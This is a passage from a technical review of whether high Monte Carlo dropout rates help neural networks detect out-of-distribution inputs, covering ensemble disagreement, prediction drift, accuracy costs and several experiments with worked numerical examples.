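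which is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 − 1/K if all K classes have equal shares. The uncertainty of an ensemble's average then splits into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{variance across members}}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\text{average } U \text{ of single members}}_{\text{individual uncertainty}}$$

This resembles the split of predictive entropy, with variance in place of mutual information. The three confident but conflicting passes in the earlier three-class table have a disagreement of 0.63 and an individual uncertainty of 0.04. Under the high-dropout proposal, unfamiliar inputs should produce this pattern.

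Members that are individually unsure also tend to disagree more, on any data. OOD images could therefore raise disagreement just by making every member less sure. To test whether unfamiliarity has a separate effect, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and OOD images with the same average individual uncertainty. If it does, the OOD images should show more disagreement at every level of uncertainty.

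The experiments used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five networks in each. Disagreement was higher on OOD images, as earlier work had found, but the difference almost disappeared once the control was applied. In the main examples, the curve relating disagreement to individual uncertainty differed by only about 1% between familiar and OOD images.

To test for significance, Abe and colleagues shuffled the familiar and OOD images together 100 times and checked how often a random split produced a difference as large as the real one. In many cases the real difference was not significant, but there were exceptions. For example, a DenseNet-169 ensemble disagreed considerably more on images with the heaviest level of random noise. They gave these exceptions little weight because they found no consistent pattern across networks and data sets. The finding is stronger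 for naturally collected images than for artificially corrupted ones.

The control could have removed a real effect along with the spurious one. To show what a real effect would look like, the researchers applied the control to a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian inference, fitted to 25 points. Posterior variance, which plays the role of disagreement, was still much higher away from those points after the control. The method can therefore detect extra disagreement when it exists.

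Disagreement in the ensembles seems to have increased with the difficulty of the image. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network that performed about equally well. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on OOD ones. With their measure of loss, the average improvement from ensembling exactly equals the members' disagreement, so the members disagreed most on the images where the larger network also helped.

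If the same holds for dropout, a detector gains little from disagreement that it couldn't get from the uncertainty of single passes. But Abe and colleagues didn't test this. Their introduction lists MC dropout among the methods for which they confirmed their results, but the appendix it cites covers only robustness, meaning how well a model performs on shifted data given its performance on familiar data. The appendix's three MC dropout models for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet did about as well on shifted data as their performance on familiar data would predict. The appendix doesn't compare disagreement between dropout passes at a fixed level of individual uncertainty.

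Dropout might do no better than separate networks, since its sub-networks have more in common. But a confident OOD prediction that rests on a few strong units, as in the one-layer model, could still change between passes. Finding out whether this happens often enough to matter would require repeating the test with dropout passes at several rates.

The OOD images also belonged to the same classes as the training images, so there was always a correct answer. They came from another source or had noise, blur or fog added. The test did not include unseen classes, where a detector is most useful.

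A comparison by Fang and colleagues seems to conflict with this result. They compared an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks with a single ResNet-50 that has about as many parameters in total. The ensemble detected OOD images better with most scores, but the single network was generally better with a gradient-based score. On iNaturalist, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 53.6% for the ensemble and 56.9% for the single network. The architectures also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ensembling. The two findings could both be correct, because an ensemble can detect better by averaging its members' outputs even if their disagreement carries no extra information.

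### Flat predictions without disagreement

An OOD input can also produce a flat prediction in a single pass. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that a network's outputs often drift towards one constant prediction as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input.

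They observed this drift on eight data sets of images and text, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. For one network trained on upright digits, the predictions for a 6 became flatter as they rotated it further.

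Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the network's layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a learned number that doesn't depend on the input. Training fits the weight matrices to the small set of directions that the features of familiar inputs occupy. The features of an OOD input line up less well with these directions, so multiplication produces smaller values, and this shrinkage accumulates across layers. Near the output, most of what remains comes from the biases. When they removed the input's signal at a late layer, the biases alone produced a prediction close to the best constant.

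Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If $n_k$ of the N training examples belong to class k, a constant prediction q has an average loss of

$$-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\ln q_k$$

This is lowest when $q_k = n_k/N$, so the best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common digits, it gives each digit 0.1. In a medical data set where 90% of the scans are healthy, it gives 0.9 to "healthy" and has an entropy of 0.33, less than half the two-class maximum of 0.69. The prediction for a scan from an unfamiliar machine could then move towards a fairly confident "healthy", and a detector that flags flat predictions might miss it.

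If every pass drifts to the same constant prediction, the average prediction is flat (for balanced classes) and mutual information is near zero. By contrast, suppose that in the one-layer model with two classes, an OOD input has a mean margin of 2 and a standard deviation of 6 across passes at a dropout rate of 0.9. Passes one standard deviation either side of the mean then give class A probabilities of about 2% and almost 100%, which is the scattered confidence that the proposal relies on.

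Suppose the activations for this input are ten times smaller. The mean margin falls to 0.2 and its standard deviation to 0.6, so the same two passes give class A probabilities of 40% and 69%. Mutual information falls from about 0.47 to 0.04. The answer still flips in about 37% of passes because the mean and the standard deviation shrank by the same factor. A detector that counts flips is therefore unaffected.

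Unequal class sizes can also remove nearly all the flips. If class A has 90% of the training examples and the output bias reflects this, the bias adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the margin in every pass. The mean margin rises to 2.4 while the spread stays at 0.6, so only about three passes in 100,000 flip, and the average probability of class A is about 90%. The prediction for a very unfamiliar input can therefore look settled on both measures.

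In an informal note, Andreas (2021) raises a similar problem for disagreement between separately trained networks. If each network learns to give a uniform prediction on OOD inputs, for example by training on some, each behaves as a good detector should, but the networks no longer disagree. Predictive entropy would then still flag these inputs, but mutual information would not. He offers this as a hypothesis, without experiments.

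Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift. Adversarial digits produced larger features and moved predictions away from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces had the same effect in a network that estimates age, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The shifted inputs in their experiments mostly still belonged to known classes, so their results are also weaker evidence about unseen classes.

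### Dropout in language models facing moral dilemmas

Dropout does sometimes flatten predictions by making sub-networks disagree. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) gave 32 openly available language models versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who is harmed, and switched dropout on while the models answered. Total entropy rose mainly because mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes, rose. The average entropy of single passes hardly changed. The models' choices also moved closer to those of human respondents.

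This doesn't show that a language model's sub-networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Showing that would require comparing the results with those for familiar questions under the same dropout, since a large rise in mutual information on both would be useless for detection. Moral dilemmas are also hard to answer for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity, and the trolley problem, a standard example, probably appears many times in the training text.

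Disagreement between sub-networks also depends on whether the language model was trained with dropout. Liu and colleagues recommend training without it for a single pass over the data. A model trained this way isn't trained to answer correctly with units missing, so nothing in its training makes its sub-networks agree, even on familiar questions. Switching dropout on afterwards might then disturb its answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions alike.

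### Is uncertainty about the label the right signal?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier's uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. That uncertainty is about which of the known labels is correct, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from the training distribution. A familiar input can have an uncertain label, like Smith and Gal's digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A classifier of cats and dogs can also confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if it has the features that separate dogs from cats.

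Uncertainty scores led to errors on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is reasonable. The scores separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On a set of striped textures that belong to no ImageNet class, the scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

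Disagreement between sub-networks doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, because the sub-networks are also trained only to distinguish the training classes. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same final features as cats, since it was never trained to tell them apart. A score based on distance between features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of just 0.54. If two inputs have the same final features, dropout applied to those features produces the same distribution of outputs for both, whatever the dropout rate. Dropout in earlier layers could still help if the inputs' features differ there.

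Li and colleagues extend the objection to epistemic uncertainty, which mutual information is meant to measure. Unlimited training data would leave no doubt about the weights, so epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, even on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with three classes and a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as they added familiar training data, and approached that of an ordinary network.

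This part of the objection applies less directly to dropout. The dropout rate is a chosen setting, and masks at a rate of 0.9 are just as random after a billion training examples as after a thousand. Passes can therefore keep disagreeing however much data the network has seen. But this also means their disagreement doesn't measure only what the network has yet to learn, which weakens the Bayesian justification for using it.

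A detector can still work if it measures label uncertainty instead of unfamiliarity itself, because the two often occur together. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the softmax confidence of single networks separated ImageNet from iNaturalist with an average AUROC of 0.87. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that simple softmax scores remain among the best available. The drift that Kang and colleagues describe gives a reason for the connection, since unfamiliar inputs often produce weaker features and so less confident outputs.

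One argument for high dropout is that an aeroplane misclassified as "dog" may have only one or two of the features the network uses to recognise dogs. The label would then depend on relatively few units, so it would often change at a high dropout rate, whereas a real dog would keep its label in most passes.

How often it happens has to be measured, and the reply doesn't help with inputs that have all the features of a known class. An AUROC of 0.87 also leaves many errors. When the same networks accepted 95% of the familiar photographs, they also accepted 58% of the OOD ones, using the same score and the same images.

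## How much accuracy does a high dropout rate cost?

A network that flags unfamiliar inputs usually has to classify the familiar ones too, and a high dropout rate can make it worse at this. Its accuracy can be measured in three ways. Single-pass accuracy is how often one random sub-network is right. Averaged accuracy is how often the average of many passes is right. Full-network accuracy is how often the network is right with dropout switched off, after training at the given rate. All three can fall as the rate rises, but by very different amounts, so an accuracy figure "at a dropout rate of 0.5" means little unless the reader knows which accuracy was measured.

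### Random errors in single passes

Yu and colleagues trained networks at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and measured two of these accuracies for each network, one with dropout on and one with dropout off. The scores are averages over 20 trained networks, and those with dropout on appear to be averages over 100 separate single passes.

| Task and measure | On, 0.1 | On, 0.3 | On, 0.5 | Off, 0.1 | Off, 0.3 | Off, 0.5 |
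|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 99.0% | 98.2% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Film ratings as five classes, accuracy | 46.9% | 46.7% | 45.9% | 47.2% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| Clicks on adverts, AUROC | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| Film ratings as numbers, squared error | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.776 | 0.780 |

(For adverts, AUROC is the probability that an advert someone clicked gets a higher score than one nobody clicked. For squared error, lower is better.)

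On the digits, the network trained at a dropout rate of 0.5 had an error rate of 3.8% with dropout on and 0.9% with dropout off. With dropout off, its error rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the network trained at 0.1, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from the single passes with dropout on. The digit network was also an easy case, because dropout acted only on its two fully connected layers, of 120 and 84 units, and not on the convolutional layers before them.

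Averaging over several passes can recover much of the accuracy lost in a single pass, because much of that loss is random. In the earlier one-layer example, 600 units favour class A, the correct class, and 400 favour class B. At a dropout rate of 0.98, a single pass is wrong 18% of the time. A majority vote over 21 passes is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, because each pass draws its own mask and it is rare for most of them to be wrong at once.

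In this model, each pass is more likely than not to agree with the full network, so with enough passes the vote always matches the full network's answer. This is only approximately true of real networks. Warde-Farley and colleagues found no significant difference between combining passes and using the full network in small networks at a dropout rate of 0.5, but the variance of the dropout noise is nine times larger at 0.9, so the approximation could be much worse there.

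If the full network's answer is wrong, more passes usually make the vote more consistently wrong. Averaging therefore can't be expected to help when training at a high dropout rate has damaged the full network.

### Why averaging doesn't repair the full network

Srivastava and colleagues derived the effect of dropout on training exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. If p is the dropout rate, training with dropout on the features minimises, on average over masks,

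$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\lVert \Gamma w\rVert^2$$

Here X holds the training inputs, y the target values and w the weights that the model uses with dropout off. Γ is a diagonal matrix that scales each weight by the overall size of its feature in the training data. The first term favours a good fit, and the second penalises large weights, as in ridge regression. The factor in front of the penalty equals the variance of the dropout noise, so it is 9 at a dropout rate of 0.9 and 49 at 0.98. At high rates, the model therefore fits the training data much less closely in order to keep its weights small.

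An example shows how much. Suppose the target always equals the value of one feature, so the correct weight is 1, and suppose the model has m identical copies of that feature. Minimising the expression above gives the copies a combined weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{p}{(1-p)\,m}}$$

The table gives the results at a dropout rate of 0.9 for an input whose correct output is 1.

| Copies of the feature | 1 | 9 | 81 |
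|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the full model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average squared error of a single pass | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Squared error of the average over many passes | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With a single copy, dropout removes it in nine passes out of ten, and the model returns 0. In the tenth, dropout multiplies the weight of 0.1 by 10, and the model returns the correct answer, 1. The average is 0.1, the same as the full model's output, and running more passes doesn't change it. With 81 copies, the full model is nearly right, most of the single-pass error is random, and averaging removes 90% of it.

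A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so shrinking all outputs equally would not change its answers. But dropout shrinks some features more than others. At a rate of 0.9, a feature with 81 copies keeps 90% of its proper weight, while a feature with one copy keeps only 10%. A digit classifier could then rely on the common strokes that many units detect and neglect a small bar that distinguishes some 7s from 1s. The formula is exact only for linear regression, so it is an analogy for deep networks. However, experiments with deep networks also show underfitting at high rates, meaning that the network does badly even on its training examples.

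### How much width can buy back

Srivastava and colleagues varied the dropout rate in an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units each, applying dropout only to the hidden layers. Test error was roughly flat for rates between 0.2 and 0.6, and rose below and above that range. The rise near zero was probably due to overfitting. At a rate of 0.9, test error was 2.7% and training error was also high, so the network was underfitting.

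They then repeated the experiment with wider layers at higher rates, so that the expected number of units left after dropout stayed at 256 in the first two hidden layers and 512 in the third. At a rate of 0.9, this cut the test error from 2.7% to 1.7%. The extra width recovered a good part of the lost accuracy, but the best rate was about 0.4.

The rule of thumb they give for width follows from the same idea. If a layer of n units works best without dropout, a network with dropout should have at least

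$$\frac{n}{1-p}$$

units in that layer. This means twice as many units at a rate of 0.5 and ten times as many at 0.9. The number of weights between two such layers grows with the square of the width, so at 0.9 it is a hundred times larger.

In the MNIST experiment, a dropout rate of 0.5 requires layers of 512, 512 and 1,024 units, or about 1.2 million weights. A rate of 0.9 requires layers of 2,560, 2,560 and 5,120 units, or about 21.7 million weights, which is 18 times as many, although an average mask leaves the same number of units active in both networks. Software could skip the inactive units, but ordinary implementations still compute them and multiply the results by zero. Fifty passes through the wider network would then take about 900 times as much computation as one pass through the narrower one.

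Dropout also slows training. Srivastava and colleagues found that a network with dropout typically takes two to three times as long to train as the same network without it, because each update fits a different random sub-network and the updates partly cancel out. They recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than usual to compensate. These figures are for ordinary dropout rates, and training with a dropout rate of 0.9 presumably takes longer still.

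How much dropout improves accuracy depends on the amount of training data. In another MNIST experiment, the network and dropout rates stayed fixed (0.5 in the hidden layers and 0.2 at the input) while the training set ranged from 100 to 50,000 images. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images. The improvement grew with more data up to a point and then declined, because a network trained on plenty of data overfits less even without dropout. Language models that see each training text only once are close to this large-data case, which fits Liu and colleagues' advice to train them without dropout.

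### Image classifiers that tolerate only low rates

Larger image classifiers can lose accuracy at far lower dropout rates than the MNIST network did. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) compared their own training method with MC dropout, whose rate they tuned as well as they could. A rate of 0.1 worked best for every architecture they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Even 0.1 worked badly for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so they settled on 0.05.

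The table compares networks trained without dropout to MC dropout at these rates, averaged over ten passes. "Augmented" means training also used randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images.

| Network and training images | No dropout | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 67.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 augmented | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 augmented | 86.0% | 82.9% |
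| ResNet-18, ImageNet augmented | 67.8% | 65.6% |

AlexNet gained about four points from dropout. Without dropout or augmentation, it had reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 67.9% on new ones, so there was a lot of overfitting for dropout to reduce. ResNet-18 lost accuracy on both training and new images, which Osawa and colleagues attribute to underfitting. The CIFAR-10 comparisons don't isolate the effect of dropout, because the networks with and without it also used different optimisers and learning rates. On ImageNet, the two networks used the same learning-rate schedule, momentum and weight penalty, so the loss of 2.2 points there, at a dropout rate of only 0.05, is better evidence about dropout.

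For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, they also report that training accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than test accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.01, 1.4 points higher at 0.1 and 7.7 points lower at 0.2. The corresponding gaps in log-likelihood, which reflects the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, were 0.34, 0.04 and −0.02. They chose 0.1 because it combined a small gap with high test accuracy.

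These gaps measure overfitting, not how much each dropout rate lowered test accuracy. It is odd for a network to do much better on new images than on its training images. This may plausibly be because the training figures came from single noisy passes and the test figures from averages of ten. If so, single passes were already several points less accurate than the average at a dropout rate of 0.2.

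Dropout also affected how confident the networks were on familiar images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.6 percentage points with MC dropout and 8.2 without dropout. The dropout network was underconfident, and its predictive entropy was high even on familiar images. This flattening of its predictions is what makes a high rate useless for detection. On ImageNet, the gap was 1.2 points with MC dropout and 6.7 without dropout, but only after what Osawa and colleagues describe as excessive tuning of the rate.

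### A very narrow network

Jin, Li and colleagues (2019) used much smaller layers in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*. Their network takes 16 sensor values from a chiller, the machine that cools water for a building's air conditioning, and classifies the chiller as healthy or as having one of six faults. It has four hidden layers of 20 units each, with dropout between them. They trained it on data from the healthy chiller and from the most severe form of each fault, and treated milder faults as unfamiliar inputs.

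One study tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the network's outputs over 100 passes. At 0.5, predictions became visibly worse even on the kinds of data the network had trained on. The study shows this in heatmaps of the averaged outputs but gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the loss is unknown. The predictions were still worse after averaging, so the randomness of single passes doesn't fully explain the decline.

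This is unsurprising given the width of the layers. At a rate of 0.5, a mask keeps about 10 of the 20 units in a layer. At 0.9, which they didn't try, it would keep about two, and it would drop all 20 about 12% of the time. If dropout follows each of the four layers, some layer would be empty in about 40% of passes, and no information about the chiller could reach the output.

Jin and colleagues chose a dropout rate of 0.1 by raising the rate until the averaged predictions on familiar data began to deteriorate quickly. They then tested the network on 12 cases, the two mildest levels of each fault. For each case, the network listed every label with a probability above 20% or a high variance across passes, and the list included the true fault all 12 times. A network without dropout, which could use only the probabilities, listed the true fault in two cases. However, the dropout network listed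 an average of 2.7 of the seven labels, compared with 1.2 for the other network, so some of the improvement came from listing more labels.

### Fine-tuning at a dropout rate of 90%

Much higher rates are practical when the network has already learned its features. *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* starts with networks trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, then fine-tunes them, which means training them further on a smaller set of images for the task of interest. During fine-tuning, it applies dropout at a rate of 0.9 to only the penultimate layer, whose output feeds the final classifier. In ResNet50, the main network in the experiments, this layer has 2,048 units, so a typical mask leaves about 205 of them active.

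The four image collections contain between 9,991 and 24,788 images each. VLCS and PACS mix several styles or sources of image, Office Home shows household objects, and Terra Incognita shows wild animals. Each collection has four parts, which share the same classes but contain different kinds of images. In PACS, for example, one part has sketches of dogs and elephants and another has photographs of them. The researchers fine-tuned on three parts and tested on the fourth, leaving out each part in turn, and averaged the four results. The table gives the average accuracy of ResNet50.

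| Dropout rate | Average | PACS | VLCS | Office Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0% | 87.3% | 78.3% | 71.4% | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.3% | 88.0% | 79.7% | 73.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.9 | 74.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 73.6% | 53.9% |
| 0.95 | 73.5% | 88.4% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 52.3% |

A dropout rate of 0.9 raised average accuracy by two percentage points, and a rate of 0.5 achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Ensembles alone were less effective. Averaging six networks fine-tuned with different settings gave 72.5%, and averaging successive versions from a single run gave 72.9%. Combining either kind of ensemble with the high dropout rate brought the average to 74.6%.

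The researchers also tested ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer with 304 million weights. A dropout rate of 0.9 raised its average accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4%, but accuracy on Office Home did not improve. They again applied dropout only to the penultimate layer, so this result doesn't show how dropping nine units in ten inside a transformer's blocks would affect accuracy.

Training from scratch worked poorly by comparison. For a ResNet50 trained on VLCS from random initial weights, the best dropout rate was close to zero, and rates above 0.5 reduced accuracy on both familiar and shifted images.

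Their explanation for the contrast is that fine-tuning mostly reweights features the network already has, which is close to a linear problem, whereas training from scratch has to create those features in the inner layers. High dropout seems to interfere with creating features but not with reweighting them. This fits the linear regression example, in which a model does well at a dropout rate of 0.9 if it has many copies of the useful feature to spread its weight over. A pretrained network has something similar, but its features are different indicators of the same class rather than identical copies.

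Ordinary training tends to leave such features unused. If the shape of the ears is enough to recognise every dog in the training images, using the snout and the tail doesn't reduce the error further, and the network may hardly use them. When dropout removes nine units in ten, the ear features are often missing, so using the snout and tail does reduce the error. The network can then recognise a dog even in a sketch that shows the ears badly. ResNet50 and ViT-L-16 are well suited to this because they have residual connections, which add the output of each block to a running total. Features from every depth therefore reach the penultimate layer, where dropout can act on all of them.

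If this explanation is right, the benefit should depend on how rich the pretrained features are. The researchers also tested this by comparing two ResNet50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images, one with a simple procedure and the other with much more varied augmentation. Fine-tuning with a dropout rate of 0.9 improved the first network by 0.6 percentage points (from 70.0% to 70.6%) and the second by 2.0 points.

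The results show that training at a dropout rate of 0.9 doesn't have to ruin the full network, which removes one of the main objections to the high-dropout proposal. They don't show whether fine-tuning at 0.9 lowers accuracy on familiar images, because the tables cover only shifted ones. They also don't include accuracy for single dropout passes or their average, because the method uses dropout only during training.

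### Redundant features could hide unfamiliar inputs

In these experiments, accuracy improved on new kinds of images from known classes, but the features behind that gain may well make images from unknown classes harder to detect. *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* doesn't measure detection, so what follows is an inference from how the method works.

Suppose a network fine-tuned at a high dropout rate recognises dogs by their ears, snout, tail and stance. A sketch of a dog has most of these features, so most sub-networks correctly classify it as a dog. But a photograph of a fox has most of them too. If fox is not one of the classes, the network should flag the photograph, and the proposal relies on the sub-networks' predictions varying when it does. Most dropout masks, however, leave enough of the dog-like features active that the sub-networks still predict "dog".

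The one-layer model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the split on a real dog widens to 700–300, as in the earlier example of redundant features, so that the model's answer almost never flips at a dropout rate of 0.9. Suppose also that a detector flags any input whose answer flips at least once in 20 passes. If the split on the fox stays at 520–480, the answer flips in 34% of passes and the detector catches the fox more than 99.9% of the time. If the fox's split widens to 560–440, the answer flips in 10% of passes and the detector catches the fox 89% of the time.

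There is reason to expect the better outcome. A network that uses only the ears can't distinguish a dog from a fox with similar ears, but one that also uses the snout, tail and stance has more features that might not match. The fox might then get votes for several classes while the real dog gets votes for one. Which effect is larger probably depends on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the known classes, since a fox is harder to detect than a teapot.

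A fairly small experiment could settle this. One could leave a class out of PACS, fine-tune the same pretrained network at dropout rates of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and then run repeated dropout passes on images of the missing class and on unfamiliar-looking images of the known classes. If the tension is real, the network fine-tuned at 0.9 would be best at classifying the known classes but worse at distinguishing the missing class from them.

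## Does detection improve in experiments that vary the dropout rate?

Experiments that vary the dropout rate give mixed results. Detection of classes the network had never seen improved up to a rate of 0.7 and then got slightly worse. Raising the rate, to as high as 0.9, didn't improve detection of the network's own mistakes. Two other experiments measured how uncertainty changes with the rate but didn't test detection.

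### Requests that a dialogue system doesn't support

Wu and colleagues tested their detector on 5,500 requests to a dialogue system. Of these, 4,500 matched one of the 150 supported intents and 1,000 matched none. Their main network was a 128-unit LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary in its hidden state. They flagged a request as unsupported when the largest entry of the averaged softmax output fell below a threshold. They changed only the dropout rate used at prediction time, so the network's weights stayed the same throughout.

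The results are F1 scores, which combine two shares. Recall (R) is the share of unsupported requests that the detector flags, and precision (P) is the share of flagged requests that really are unsupported:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is low if the detector misses many unsupported requests or flags many supported ones. The table gives F1 as a percentage for each dropout rate.

| Passes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
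|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 64.0 |
| 100 | 60.8 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

F1 was 50.1 with dropout off, and every setting in the table scored higher. Ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.7 did better than 1,000 passes at 0.3, and added about one second to the total running time rather than about 148.

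Running more passes reduced the advantage of a 0.7 dropout rate over 0.3, but only from 9.6 points at 10 passes to 7.5 at 1,000. The one-layer model can't easily explain a gap that large, because in that model the rate doesn't affect the ranking once there are enough passes.

The drop at 0.8 is about one point with 100 or 1,000 passes. Wu and colleagues averaged ten tests for each figure but don't report how much the tests varied, so the drop may be noise. It may instead be a real effect of the small hidden state, since a mask at 0.8 keeps only about 26 of 128 units. The experiment stopped at 0.8, so it didn't test the rates around 0.9 in the high-dropout proposal.

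They also measured how far the averaged prediction was from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals $\ln K - H[\bar p]$. With 150 intents, it ranges from 0 for a uniform prediction to about 5.01 for one that gives a single intent all the probability. The table shows the mean over all requests of each kind.

| Passes | Unsupported requests | Supported requests | Difference |
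|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 | 4.74 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 4.36 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 4.31 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 4.30 | 2.06 |

The first row probably describes the network with dropout off, because its F1 is the same as the ordinary network's. Turning dropout on and averaging ten passes moved both kinds of prediction towards uniform, but it moved the unsupported ones nearly three times as far. Either flatter predictions in each pass or disagreement between passes could explain this.

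The change between 10 and 1,000 passes must come from disagreement, because running more passes doesn't change how flat a typical single pass is. Over that range, the distance fell by 0.35 for unsupported requests and 0.06 for supported ones. So the sub-networks disagreed more on unfamiliar requests, which is a premise of the high-dropout argument. However, Wu and colleagues didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar requests on which the individual sub-networks were equally uncertain. In Abe and colleagues' ensembles, most of the extra disagreement disappeared with that control.

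The choice of score also made a large difference. The next table compares softmax confidence with predictive entropy, each with dropout off and with 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.7.

| Score | Dropout | Unsupported requests caught | F1 | Accuracy on supported requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Off | 45.6% | 50.1 | 87.3% |
| Softmax confidence | On | 68.4% | 70.1 | 88.6% |
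| Predictive entropy | Off | 68.0% | 68.1 | 88.7% |
| Predictive entropy | On | 71.7% | 72.0 | 88.7% |

Replacing softmax confidence with entropy raised F1 by about 18 points without any dropout. Adding dropout to the entropy score raised F1 by only another four. With entropy scoring, dropout also raised F1 by just under four points when Wu and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, and when they trained on data with unequal numbers of examples per intent.

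The comparison of dropout rates used softmax confidence, the weaker of the two scores. Entropy with dropout off had a higher F1 than softmax confidence with 1,000 passes at a rate of 0.5. A high rate may therefore help partly by making up for a poor score, and the best rate could be different, or matter less, with entropy.

Accuracy on supported requests did not fall at a dropout rate of 0.7. With softmax confidence it rose by 1.3 percentage points, but this figure seems to count a supported request as an error when the detector flags it. If so, some of the rise comes from fewer false alarms rather than better classification. Wu and colleagues report accuracy only for this dropout rate, so their results don't show how accuracy changes as the rate increases.

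### Catching the network's own mistakes

Weiss and Tonella tested dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9 on three image tasks: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and European traffic signs. For each task, they trained ten networks at every rate and used the same rate for the dropout passes. They tried four scores: predictive entropy, mutual information, averaged softmax confidence, and the share of passes that disagree with the overall answer. In their wider experiments, which used up to 100 passes, about 20 were enough for most of these scores.

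They used average precision to measure how well each score picked out the network's errors. This metric ranks the inputs from most to least uncertain, calculates the share of errors among the inputs up to and including each error, and averages those shares. If only the first and third of four ranked inputs are errors, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is about 0.83.

Average precision hardly changed up to a dropout rate of 0.7 on two of the tasks, but on CIFAR-10 it declined gradually from a rate of about 0.4. (The paper also lists CIFAR-10 among the flat results, where it probably should list traffic signs.) Raising the rate above 0.7 could make the scores clearly worse. Weiss and Tonella conclude that raising the rate artificially to create more randomness is unnecessary and can do harm.

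If a higher dropout rate causes more errors, average precision can stay flat even though the ranking has become less informative, because the score expected by chance goes up. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of errors. In the main experiment, the dropout networks misclassified about 3% of ordinary digits and 25% of corrupted ones, so a random ranking would score about 0.03 on ordinary digits and 0.25 on corrupted digits.

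The experiment also provides little evidence about unseen classes. Weiss and Tonella use "out-of-distribution" for images with added noise, blur and similar damage, which still belong to known classes. They evaluated the ordinary and corrupted images separately, so they didn't test whether the scores could distinguish the two. A perfect detector of corruption would give every image in the corrupted set the same high score, and its average precision on that set would be no better than chance.

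### How the spread of predictions changes

A larger spread of predictions doesn't guarantee better detection. *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, by Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, illustrates this with figures for individual inputs in an experiment.

The researchers trained a network at a dropout rate of 0.5 to predict median house values in California districts. They then varied the rate from 0.1 to 0.9 at prediction time only, with 25, 100 and 1,000 passes. The network has five hidden layers of 1,000 or 2,000 units, so even a rate of 0.9 leaves at least 100 units per layer active on average.

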